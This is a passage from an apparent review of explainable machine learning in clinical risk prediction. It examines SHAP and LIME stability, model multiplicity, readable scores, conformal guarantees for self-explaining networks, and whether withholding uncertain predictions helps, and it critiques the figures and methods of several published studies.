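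In this experiment, uncertainty and unstable explanations again have a common cause, which is the noise in the inputs. Some cases were probably withheld because they had received a lot of noise, and their explanations would have been unstable anyway. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from withholding inputs with a lot of noise and how much came from the cases themselves.

A further comparison used average stability and added LIME explanations of the neural network.

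| Dataset | SHAP on the forest, none withheld | SHAP on the forest, 70% withheld | LIME on the network, none withheld | LIME on the network, 70% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.797 | 0.747 | 0.722 |
| Bean | 0.821 | 0.959 | 0.635 | 0.712 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.976 | 0.751 | 0.828 |

On Wine, LIME's average stability fell as more cases were withheld, from 0.747 to 0.729, 0.725 and finally 0.722. The 70% of cases that the rule withheld must have averaged about 0.758, so it discarded slightly more stable explanations than it kept. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the Wine results as nearly constant, which is fair given a standard deviation of about 0.11 between cases. But they also conclude that withholding does not make explanations worse, and here it did slightly. This pair differs in both the model and the explanation method, so it isn't clear which is responsible.

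### Whether the explanations are also less faithful

An unstable explanation may still describe the model correctly. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness by replacing the inputs that SHAP ranked highest, from one input up to five, with their medians from the training data. If those inputs drove the prediction, replacing them should change it a lot. Predictions changed much more for the 50 least uncertain cases than for the 50 most uncertain ones. They conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions do not reliably identify the important inputs.

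The results don't show that uncertain predictions get worse explanations, because faithfulness was measured by the change in squared log-odds. Suppose one case has a predicted probability of 99% and another 55%, and removing the leading inputs brings both to 50%. The first prediction moves by 4.6 on the log-odds scale and the second by 0.2, or about 21 and 0.04 when squared. The second change is smaller because that prediction started closer to 50%. The explanations could still be equally faithful, since in both cases the listed inputs accounted for the whole difference from 50%.

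The researchers sensibly chose log-odds because very confident predictions hardly move on the probability scale. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes a 50% prediction to 27%, but a 99% prediction only to 97.3%. Using log-odds removes the probability scale's bias against confident cases, but introduces a bias in their favour.

In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) tested explanations of models that classify time series, including electrocardiograms. They replaced the stretches of each recording that the explanation ranked as most important with random values. The drop in the model's score depends partly on the quality of the explanation and partly on how close the case is to the decision boundary. When they trained a model on artificial data so that its probabilities reflected the distance from the boundary, the drops became more consistent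 across cases, but the order of the six explanation methods did not change. This test can therefore show which method is better on average, but it is a poor way to compare confident cases with uncertain ones.

A fairer version would compare the change from removing a case's leading inputs with the change from removing the same number of randomly chosen inputs from that case. Mikriukov and colleagues included a group of randomly chosen cases but no randomly chosen inputs.

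The closest thing to a control is in their appendix. They added columns of random noise to the data, retrained the forest and the logistic regression, and measured what share of the total attribution went to the original inputs. This share was lower for uncertain cases than for the least uncertain ones. Using a share removes much, but not all, of the problem with the log-odds scale. For example, if the noise columns' attributions total 0.04 in every case, the original inputs' share is 91% when their attributions total 0.40 and 71% when they total 0.10.

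This test has a more basic problem as a measure of faithfulness. A flexible model trained on random columns will make some use of them by chance. If the forest used a noise column for an uncertain case, an explanation that lists that column is correct. The appendix suggests that uncertain predictions depend more on irrelevant inputs. That would matter a great deal to a doctor, because the listed reasons could be meaningless, but the fault would lie in the model rather than the explanation.

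### Unstable explanations of confident predictions

Explanations can also change when the case and the model stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained models, each time with a different sample of 100 reference cases. The data covered income, two kinds of credit and diabetes. The diabetes dataset, with 392 records, was the only medical one.

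In the paper's opening example, a model rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of the explanation software lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main factors. Another run lists savings, checking account status and credit history. The two lists share no factors, although the prediction is the same.

Predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had more variable explanations than confident predictions did, which fits the results for wine, beans and rice. But explanations of confident predictions also varied widely, and on one of the credit datasets they could vary more than those of uncertain ones. On small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while on large datasets rerunning SHAP usually changed them more.

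This makes sense because an unlucky sample of reference cases can affect the explanation for any patient, even when the prediction is confident. The forest results above largely avoided this problem because SHAP has an exact algorithm for trees. A hospital that used the sampled version would have a second source of instability in its explanations, and the model's uncertainty would be a poor predictor of it.

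### Pancreatic cysts

The closest clinical evidence concerns diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tests a model that uses MRI scans to judge whether a cyst is low-risk or already contains high-grade abnormal cells or cancer. The test covered 170 cysts from seven centres, all with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis.

The model classified 67.1% of the cysts correctly. It was right about 87 of the 107 low-risk cysts (81.3%), but only 27 of the 63 high-risk ones (42.9%). Calling every cyst low-risk would have been right 62.9% of the time. Aktas and colleagues selected difficult cases and expect better results in ordinary practice.

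The model combines a random forest, which uses measurements of the cyst's texture and shape, with a neural network that reads the image. To measure uncertainty, the researchers paired 30 randomised runs of the network with each of the forest's 47 trees and calculated the entropy of the average prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy averaged 0.72 for correct predictions and 0.78 for wrong ones. The model was wrong about most high-risk cysts, but their entropy averaged 0.76, only slightly above the 0.73 for low-risk cysts.

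Aktas and colleagues then summed the absolute SHAP values for each case and called the total the strength of the explanation. This total had a correlation of −0.41 with uncertainty, so more uncertain predictions tended to have smaller attributions. LIME's totals had a correlation of about zero. They infer that the strength of a SHAP explanation reflects the reliability of the prediction, and that SHAP may therefore be more useful to radiologists than LIME.

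Additivity could produce at least part of this result. The absolute values must add up to at least the distance between the forest's prediction $p$ and its average prediction $\bar p$:

$$\sum_i |\phi_i| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_i \phi_i\Bigr| = |p - \bar p|.$$

Suppose the average was 0.37, the share of high-risk cysts in the study. The total must then be at least 0.53 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.27 for a prediction of 0.1, but only 0.13 for a prediction of 0.5, where entropy is highest. Confident predictions would therefore tend to have larger totals even if the explanations of uncertain ones were just as good. LIME's coefficients do not have to add up to the prediction, so this link is not built into them and their correlation of zero is expected.

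The correlation between attribution size and uncertainty is far from perfect, partly because SHAP and LIME explained only the random forest, while the uncertainty came from the forest and the network together. If the forest gave a confident prediction and the network did not, the attributions could be large even though the uncertainty was high.

Attribution size is also an odd measure of an explanation's quality, because a large attribution to the wrong feature is worse than a small one to the right feature. The study did not test whether the explanations of uncertain cases changed under noise or misreported what the forest had used, so it does not settle whether uncertain predictions get worse explanations.

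### Three children with heart defects

*Maximizing Survival in Pediatric Congenital Cardiac Surgery Using Machine Learning* (Mauricio, Cárdenas-Grandez and colleagues, 2024) does study prognosis, but covers only three explained predictions. The team trained a boosted-tree model to predict death after heart surgery in children and used LIME to explain the predictions. The model predicted no chance of survival for the first child, who died, and a 96% chance for the second, who survived. It predicted a 93% risk of death for the third, who also survived.

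For each child, the researchers separately added up the influences that supported the prediction and those that opposed it. They subtracted the opposing total from the supporting total, then divided the result by the opposing total. They suggest that a ratio below 1 might be a sign of a wrong prediction.

| Child | Prediction | Supporting | Opposing | Reported ratio | Ratio from the listed influences |
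|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Death, correct | 65 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second | Survival, correct | 63 | 36 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | Death, wrong | 54 | 28 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

The article's text gives totals of 62 and 25 for the second child, but the influences it lists add up to 63 and 36. With those sums, the correct prediction has a lower ratio than the wrong one, so the suggested warning sign disappears.

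Some of LIME's reasons look odd for both survivors. For the third child, LIME listed a long aortic clamping time of 110 minutes as a reason to expect survival. For the second, it listed a short time of 35 minutes as a reason to expect death. Yet the researchers treat shorter clamping as an improvement when they simulate better care. Clamping time is closely tied to time on the heart-lung machine, so the model or LIME may have divided the effect between the two in a strange way. One of the two predictions was correct and the other was wrong, and the model was more than 90% confident in both.

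The model's confidence may be misleading. Only 77 of the 565 children in the data had died, so the researchers resampled the deaths until there were 462, about six records for each child who died. They set aside the test cases afterwards, so most of the deaths in the test set probably had exact copies in the training data. The model's perfect record in predicting those deaths is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy. The third child's survival is not strong evidence against the model, because if a 93% risk was correct, 7 of every 100 such children would survive.

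### The missing test in prognosis

A limited literature search found no prognosis study that directly compared the quality of explanations for certain and uncertain predictions. The closest study, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), measured only how much the predictions changed when models were retrained. It retrained models 100 times on data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatment, to predict death within 30 days. The neural networks' predictions varied considerably for high-risk patients. Most of these patients were well above the study's 7% threshold, so retraining would rarely have changed the decision to treat them.

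Because SHAP values are additive, these patients' values would also have to change from one retraining to the next, unless the average prediction happened to move by the same amount. Their doctors would be fairly sure what to do, but could not rely on the size of the SHAP values. It is still unknown whether the ranking of the features would change too, or whether each model's explanations would be more sensitive to small errors in these patients' records.

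A study could test whether uncertain predictions get worse explanations by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. For example, it could include 200 patients with a risk of about 30%, half with a narrow interval around that figure and half with a wide one. Each patient's attributions would add up to about the same total, so additivity could not create a difference between the groups. The researchers could then change each blood test result by the laboratory's usual measurement error and see which group's explanations changed more. To check faithfulness, they could remove the leading inputs and, separately, the same number of random ones from each patient's record.

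## Whether transparent models avoid the problem

A transparent model settles the question of faithfulness, because the terms it adds up are also its explanation.

Even when a model is transparent, another model fitted to the same patients, and equally accurate across all of them, could explain a patient's risk differently. The lactate term in the earlier additive model could also change a lot if the model were refitted to a new sample of patients.

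### One prediction, two rankings

Model multiplicity means that many models have nearly equal accuracy but differ on individual patients or in their reasons. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume define the competing models as all those whose error on test patients comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \Bigl\{ f \in \mathcal{H} : L_{\text{test}}(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} L_{\text{test}}(g) + \varepsilon \Bigr\}.$$

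Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models under consideration, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average error. Other researchers call this a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. No rule fixes $\varepsilon$, so whether two models count as equally good depends partly on the value chosen.

Suppose a second black box, just as accurate overall, also gives the earlier intensive care patient a predicted risk of 0.50 against an average of 0.10, but relies more on lactate.

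| | Age-led model | Lactate-led model |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk given only age | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Risk given only lactate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Risk given both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP value for age | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| SHAP value for lactate | 0.15 | 0.325 |

In the lactate-led model, age adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, which averages to 0.075. Lactate gets the remaining 0.325. Each model's values add up to 0.40 and describe that model correctly, but the two sets rank age and lactate in opposite orders.

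If these were the only two plausible models, the entropy measure described at the start would put the patient's epistemic uncertainty at zero, because their predictions are identical. A measure based on the spread of predictions can't detect when models make the same prediction for different reasons.

### Two readable scores

Readable models can differ in the same way. Suppose developers fit two short scores to the same patients. Both start at a log-odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. The age score adds 1.4 for being over 70 and 0.8 for a high lactate. The lactate score adds 0.4 and 1.8 for the same findings.

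| Patient | Risk from the age score | Risk from the lactate score |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, high lactate | 50% | 50% |
| Over 70, normal lactate | 31% | 14% |
| Younger, high lactate | 20% | 40% |
| Younger, normal lactate | 10% | 10% |

The scores disagree only about patients who have one risk factor without the other. Suppose those patients make up 40 of every 1,000, and their true risks are 22% and 29%, each about halfway between the two scores' predictions. Both scores would then be about equally wrong for these patients, but the errors would barely affect an average over all patients.

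Both scores put the risk for a patient over 70 with a high lactate at 50%. The main reason is age on the age score and lactate on the lactate score. A doctor can check the sum on either score and find it correct. But if a repeat test shows a normal lactate, the risk falls to 31% on the age score and 14% on the lactate score. A unit that treats above 20% would then treat the patient only if it used the age score.

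Transparency still helps here, because anyone who has both scores can see in a minute where they differ, while finding the same difference between two neural networks would take many test records. But a hospital usually buys or builds only one score, and no one could tell from that score that the other exists.

### How far individual risks differ

The largest clinical comparison, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (*BMJ*, 2020), used the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England to predict cardiovascular disease with 19 techniques. Twelve were families of machine learning models, and the rest were regression and survival models, including QRISK3. The models had similar calibration and C statistics of about 0.87, meaning that they ranked a patient who developed the disease above one who did not about 87% of the time.

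Predicted risks for individual patients still varied widely between models, especially for patients at higher risk. Patients with a risk of about 10% from QRISK3 had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% from a random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% from a neural network. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a risk of 7.5%, and 57.8% of them would have fallen below that threshold with another model.

Some of this gap comes from an error in many of the machine learning models, which didn't account for censoring. Censoring happens when a patient's records stop before the follow-up period ends, for example because the patient moves away. Suppose 1,000 patients have a ten-year risk of 10%, and 400 of them leave after five years. The records would contain only about 80 of the 100 expected events. A model that counts everyone who left as healthy would estimate the risk at 8%. The C statistic doesn't detect this error, because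 lowering every risk by a fifth leaves the ranking unchanged.

The differences between QRISK3 and the neural network fit this account, since the middle 95% ranged from −23.2 to 0.1 percentage points and so nearly all were in the same direction. The study recommends survival models that handle censoring and that people can understand, such as QRISK3. However, predictions also varied among models of the same type, so censoring may not explain all the variation.

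*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) later found similar variation in predictions for deep vein thrombosis. The models performed similarly, but their individual predictions varied widely. Miller and Blume say the differences were large enough to change decisions about individual patients. They also cite a 2022 study in which retraining one deep learning model on identical data significantly changed how it ranked high-risk patients, which matters if a hospital offers scarce care to those at the top of the list.

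Riley and Collins studied the stability of clinical prediction models in 2023. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) treats any fitted model as one of a "multiverse" of models that other samples of patients could have produced. Miller and Blume add that a neural network can change even when it is retrained on the same patients, because training starts from random values and processes the records in random order.

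To compare these two sources of variation, Miller and Blume trained each type of model 100 times on simulated data with five inputs, two of which were pure noise. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the table gives the width of the range that held the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. "New sample" means new training patients each time, and "same sample" means that only the random settings changed.

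| Model | Fitted numbers | New sample of 500 | New sample of 5,000 | Same sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 26 points | 8 points | 0 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms | 21 | 41 points | 13 points | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 39 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49 points | 15 points | 14 points |

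Plain logistic regression was clearly the steadiest, although a variation of 26 points is enough to move a patient from moderate to high risk. With 500 patients, the polynomial version, which adds squares and products of the inputs, varied slightly more than the smaller neural network, even though a person could write out the polynomial's 21 coefficients. Plain regression therefore seems steadier because it has few numbers to fit, and a readable model loses this advantage as it grows.

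Two features of the test favour regression. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic model, and a standard solver always gives logistic regression the same answer on the same data. When Miller and Blume fitted the plain regression with the randomised training used for neural networks, its predictions varied by 8 points on a fixed sample. They describe the effect of random settings on the networks as comparable to that of new data, but this overstates the effect for 500 patients. At that sample size, the larger network's predictions varied by 14 points with random settings and by 49 with new data.

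They also measured how often two retrained models would lead to different treatment decisions for the same patient. If 30 of 100 models recommend treatment, 42% of pairs disagree. The figure peaks at about 50%, when the models split evenly. In the simulation, disagreement was concentrated near the treatment threshold and fell sharply away from it.

Averaging can reduce the variation. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) notes that combining the predictions of many bootstrap models makes individual risks steadier, and proposes using the bootstrap during training to make a single model more stable. Simple scores can stay readable after averaging. For example, the average of the two invented scores adds 0.9 for age over 70 and 1.3 for a high lactate. For the patients on whom the original scores disagreed,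 it would give risks of 21% and 29%, close to the assumed true values. But it would always rank lactate above age, so a doctor could no longer see that the order was uncertain.

These studies measured risks rather than reasons. The best clinical evidence about the reasons in readable models comes from *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, a short summary by Markus, Kors and colleagues of their work on health records. They report that the variables included in prediction models, and even the signs of the coefficients, were unstable. The same drug could therefore raise the predicted risk in one version of a readable score and lower it in another. Markus and colleagues warn against using such models to identify risk factors, but they still lean towards readable models because a post-hoc explanation may also misreport what the model did.

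### Agreement as a warning sign

A developer who can't tell which of several good models relies on the right inputs can at least check whether their explanations agree. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested this idea for business research. They simulated 81 datasets, so they knew how much each input mattered and in which direction. For each dataset, they took ten models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another and ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

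They then measured whether agreement among the models went with explanations that were true of the data. The table gives the correlations across datasets.

| Explanation and what it had to recover | Correlation with agreement on explanations | Correlation with agreement on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, order of importance | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| SHAP, direction of effect | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| LIME, order of importance | 0.70 | 0.02 |
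| LIME, direction of effect | 0.22 | 0.13 |

When equally good models ranked the inputs alike, the ranking tended to be right. Agreement on predictions was almost useless for judging the ranking, as the age-led and lactate-led models would suggest. Neither kind of agreement helped much in judging whether a finding raises or lowers the risk, which may be what a doctor cares about most. For SHAP, agreement on explanations was no better for this than agreement on predictions.

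Part of the strong correlation follows from logic, since if all ten rankings are close to the truth, they must also be close to one another. But rankings can agree and still be wrong, because ten models can share a mistake, as the refitted models in Marx and colleagues' example did. Disagreement is therefore more reliable as a sign of error than agreement is as a sign of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also averaged the explanations of the ten models, which improved the direction of SHAP values somewhat, but some datasets still had badly wrong explanations. They conclude that SHAP and LIME can suggest hypotheses about the data but can't confirm them. The test applied to whole datasets and included no patients, so it doesn't show that agreement about one patient makes that patient's explanation more reliable.

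Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, made a similar comparison on medical records, where the right explanation is not known. Of the 615 records, 540 come from blood donors and 75 from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. The task is to classify the stage of disease from age, sex and ten blood tests, which is diagnosis rather than prognosis. Alalawi trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and three models built from decision trees (a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM), then compared their SHAP rankings using correlation, where 1 means the same order.

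| Models compared | Correlation of SHAP rankings |
|---|---|
| Tree-based models with one another | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Logistic regression with tree-based models | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Support vector machine with tree-based models | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Logistic regression with support vector machine | 0.70 |

The liver enzyme AST ranked first in all five models, which is some evidence that it matters to the prediction. The rest of the ranking depended more on the type of model. The tree-based models agreed almost perfectly, but this is limited support for their ranking because models built in similar ways may share the same biases. Alalawi also used an exact version of SHAP for the tree-based models and a sampled version for the other two, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

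These rankings are averages over 50 test records. If the records resembled the whole dataset, only about six came from people with liver disease, and the averages mostly describe healthy donors.

The LIME results for single records are closer to what a doctor would see. For one representative record of cirrhosis, the enzyme GGT counted towards the diagnosis in three models and against it in the other two, including the logistic regression. Bilirubin counted towards it in all three tree-based models and against it in the support vector machine. Albumin had the same sign in all five models. Alalawi did not repeat the LIME runs to see how much the weights changed by chance, so some of these reversals could be sampling noise. A doctor who saw only one of the five explanations would not know that the models agreed on albumin's sign but not on GGT's.

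### Accuracy on clinical tables

Readable models are not always as accurate as black boxes, and a small dataset can make the comparison misleading, as Alalawi's results show. On a single test set of 123 records, logistic regression had the highest F1 score averaged over the four groups, at 0.79. When he repeated the test on many different splits of the data, logistic regression came last with 0.59, against 0.65 for XGBoost and LightGBM.

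In the main repeated test, logistic regression classified 88.3% of records correctly and LightGBM 94.6%. Labelling every record a healthy donor would have been correct for 87.8%. The tree-based models had a real advantage here, but its size is uncertain because there were only 21 to 30 patients at each stage of disease. Alalawi left nearly all the models' settings at their defaults, and a better-tuned regression might have narrowed the gap. The regression's lower accuracy also makes the SHAP rankings harder to compare, since they may differ only because one model is less accurate.

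Miller and Blume found that logistic regression and neural networks performed almost equally well on data from the GUSTO-I heart attack trial. Both were right about 92% to 93% of the time, but only 7% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been as accurate. The models' average errors were also close. This is weak evidence about black-box models in general, because Miller and Blume chose models with comparable performance to study their stability.

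The English cardiovascular study is stronger evidence because it searched for the best settings within each family of machine learning models and had millions of patients. It still found discrimination no better than that of the survival models. Barreñada and colleagues cite a 2019 systematic review that found no performance benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction. The readable stroke model mentioned earlier is consistent with these findings.

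Comparisons that favour machine learning are sometimes unequal. *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction* tested models on 222,998 Korean adults. A neural network developed for this population had a C statistic of 0.751, and an existing risk equation had 0.738, so the network ranked 13 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. Some of this difference may come from training on Korean patients rather than from using a neural network, so a fair comparison would use a transparent model fitted to the same people.

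Markus and colleagues found that requiring a transparent model reduced accuracy somewhat, by an amount that varied from task to task. For ordinary risk scores, the loss is often small enough that developers should have to show that a black box is worth its disadvantages. When a black box is clearly more accurate, a hospital has to weigh its better average predictions against explanations and risk estimates that may change more with retraining.

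Images, free text and continuous signals are different because a single pixel, word or electrocardiogram reading means little by itself. A score with one term for each would be neither accurate nor readable. Tjeerd van Staa, an author of the English study, doubted that machine learning was ready for risk prediction but thought it might help with imaging, according to the University of Manchester's *Revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients*. Grote pointed out that most of the cases in which neural networks do extremely well involve images.

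### Guarantees for self-explaining networks

A self-explaining network is a compromise for such data. One common type, the concept bottleneck model, first estimates whether named features are present, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and then makes its prediction from those estimates. The named features are therefore part of the model's own calculation, but the model can still be wrong about whether a feature is present.

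Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, add a guarantee to these features. They set aside cases in which people have recorded the true features, and give each case an error score:

$$s = \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} |c_j - h_j| + \lambda \sum_{j \notin \text{top } K} |c_j - h_j|.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $h_j$ is the network's estimate between 0 and 1. The first sum covers the $K$ features with the highest estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rest. With 99 set-aside cases and a target error rate of 10%, the 90th smallest score becomes the limit. For a new case, the software keeps every combination of features whose score is at or below the limit.

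Suppose the limit is 1.0 and $\lambda$ is 1. For a new X-ray, the network's estimates are 0.9 for fluid, 0.6 for an enlarged heart and 0.2 for a collapsed lung. Fluid with an enlarged heart scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, and fluid alone scores 0.9. Every other combination scores above 1.0. The doctor can see that fluid is well supported, a collapsed lung is unlikely, and the enlarged heart is in doubt.

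If new cases come from the same source as the set-aside ones, the true combination will be among those kept at least 90% of the time, even if the network is poor, though a poor network will produce longer lists. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. This condition could fail if the new X-rays came from another hospital. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the results for unusual patients could be much worse.

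Qian and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, not on clinical data. With a target error rate of 10%, the method missed the true features in 9.4% of digit cases and 9.1% of photographs. A simpler method with no guarantee had an error rate of 7.3% on the photographs when the target was 5%. The self-explaining networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on both datasets, but these tasks suit them unusually well. The digit task, for example, was to place each digit in a range such as 4 to 5, and the named feature was the digit itself.

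They also claim a guarantee for the final prediction, which the software derives from the range of plausible features. It is hard to see how this guarantee could hold for prognosis. Suppose the network identifies every feature perfectly, and half of the patients with a certain combination of features die. The method would allow for almost no error in the features, so it would predict the same single outcome for all these patients and be wrong about half of them. This problem does not arise with digits, because knowing the digit determines the range.

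Even for the features, the guarantee covers only whether they are present, not how much each one counted. Two networks could both identify fluid and an enlarged heart in a patient and estimate a 50% risk, one mainly because of the fluid and the other mainly because of the heart.

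## Whether a model's confidence can decide which patients get an explanation

A hospital's policy of explaining only confident predictions can be no better than the confidence score it uses. Developers usually test such a score by withholding the least confident predictions, a few more at a time, and counting the errors among the rest.

### Errors among the predictions that remain

Selective prediction lets a model withhold its prediction when its uncertainty passes a threshold. If $c(x)$ is the model's confidence about patient $x$, $\hat y$ the predicted outcome and $y$ the real one, a threshold $\tau$ gives

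$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\bigl(c(x)\ge\tau\bigr), \qquad \text{error}(\tau) = P\bigl(\hat y \ne y \mid c(x)\ge\tau\bigr).$$

Coverage is the share of predictions the model keeps. Plotting the error against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The table shows the error under three invented confidence scores for one model, which gives the wrong prediction for 100 of 1,000 patients.

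| Predictions kept | Useful score | Uninformative score | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 700 | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| 400 | 2% | 10% | 15% |

With the misleading score, the model is wrong most often when it is most confident, so withholding the uncertain cases makes the rest worse.

The area under the curve is the average error over all levels of coverage. If predictions are withheld at random, this equals the model's overall error. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports that accuracy rose from 93.33% to at least 95% when only the most confident 70% of predictions were kept. The paper gives an area of 0.0662 and calls this better than random, but withholding at random would give 0.0667, which is only slightly higher. If both results describe the same curve, withholding by confidence must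 do worse than random at some other level of coverage, perhaps among the most confident predictions.

The right threshold depends on how bad it is to withhold a prediction compared with making a wrong one. Kompa and colleagues describe a rule that assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong prediction and $\alpha$ to a withheld one. If a calibrated model predicts the more likely of two outcomes, its chance of error at a risk of $p$ is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Withholding whenever that chance exceeds $\alpha$ minimizes the expected penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model would give no answer for risks between 20% and 80%.

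A good curve is not enough to justify withholding explanations, because it can't show that the confidence score separates patients like B from patients like A. The case for withholding concerned only patients like B. But the model will be wrong about half of all patients like A whichever outcome it predicts, so withholding their explanations also lowers the error among the remaining patients. The curve can still expose a bad confidence score.

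### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, ran a large clinical test of withholding uncertain predictions. The task was to identify which of 25 conditions a patient had during an intensive care stay, so it was closer to diagnosis than prognosis. They trained five networks on 7,841 samples from the MIMIC databases. Each sample paired a patient's record over time with a chest X-ray. One network used only the records, another used only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two. The researchers withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, those closest to 50%.

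The table shows how well each network ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second column averages this score over all thresholds.

| Network | No predictions withheld | Average as uncertain ones are withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 |
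| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 |

Withholding made the average ranking worse for all five networks, but the effect differed between common and rarer conditions. With MedFuse, the ranking improved for all nine conditions that affected at least 23% of the training patients, including heart failure, where it rose from 0.792 to 0.842. Among the 16 rarer conditions, it improved only for conduction disorders of the heart, and only slightly. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke and affected 8% of the training patients, it fell from 0.856 to 0.560.

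Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to MedFuse's poor calibration on the rarer conditions. Its calibration error averaged 2.1 percentage points overall, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition and 8.9 points among those who did not. They conclude that the low overall figure hides severe overconfidence.

However, a perfectly calibrated model would show a similar gap. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 7% risk of gastrointestinal bleeding, and 7 of them have it. The model is 93% confident that each patient doesn't have it, which is 93 points too high for the 7 who do and 7 points too low for the 93 who don't. MedFuse's errors for this condition, which affected 7% of training patients, were 90 and 7 points. Sorting patients by outcome instead of predicted risk makes almost any model look badly calibrated for a rare condition.

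The drop in ranking also does not show that withholding increased the number of mistakes. One example is a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model for a rare condition.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 45 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 |

Both risks are below 50%, so the model predicts "no condition" for everyone and is wrong about 85 of 1,000 patients, or 8.5%. If it withholds the 100 predictions closest to 50%, it is wrong about 45 of the remaining 900, or 5%. But its ranking score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, because the remaining patients all have the same predicted risk. Lechuga López and colleagues report ranking, not the share of wrong predictions, so their main results don't show whether withholding lowered the error.

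Lechuga López and colleagues tried to repair the models, and the results fit this account. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, left the average at 0.705. It normally multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, so it can't change which predictions are closest to 50%. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but the overall calibration error also rose, from 2.1 to 4.9 points. They describe the gains for individual conditions as small and rarely significant.

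The study is still a warning to hospitals that want to withhold explanations for high-entropy predictions. In the hypothetical example, the 100 patients who would get no explanation are the ones at highest risk, and they include 40 of the 85 who have the condition. The other 45 would get a confident, well-explained prediction that they don't have it.

### Confident and wrong

Some confident errors are unavoidable, such as those for the 45 patients in the last example who had the condition even though their predicted risk of 5% was correct. Others come from faults in the model. This may have happened in the pancreatic cyst study, where the model misclassified most high-risk cysts with hardly more uncertainty than it showed for low-risk ones.

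One such fault is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in most of the training data for the wrong reason. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

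Jones and colleagues tested withholding a model's less confident predictions on 156,848 of these X-rays and on four datasets of photographs and text. In each dataset, the group for which the model was least accurate had a disproportionate number of confident errors. On the X-rays, withholding more predictions sometimes raised this group's accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, the group's accuracy fell steadily as the model withheld more predictions.

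A heat map might expose the shortcut in a treated patient by marking the tube. An untreated patient has no tube, so the map may show nothing suspicious, even though this is the patient for whom the shortcut causes the error.

Unfamiliar patients can also get confident predictions. Take the earlier patient with a lactate of 12, when no training patient had a lactate above 8. Suppose the hospital uses a logistic regression in which the log-odds of death are

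$$-3 + 0.5 \times \text{lactate}.$$

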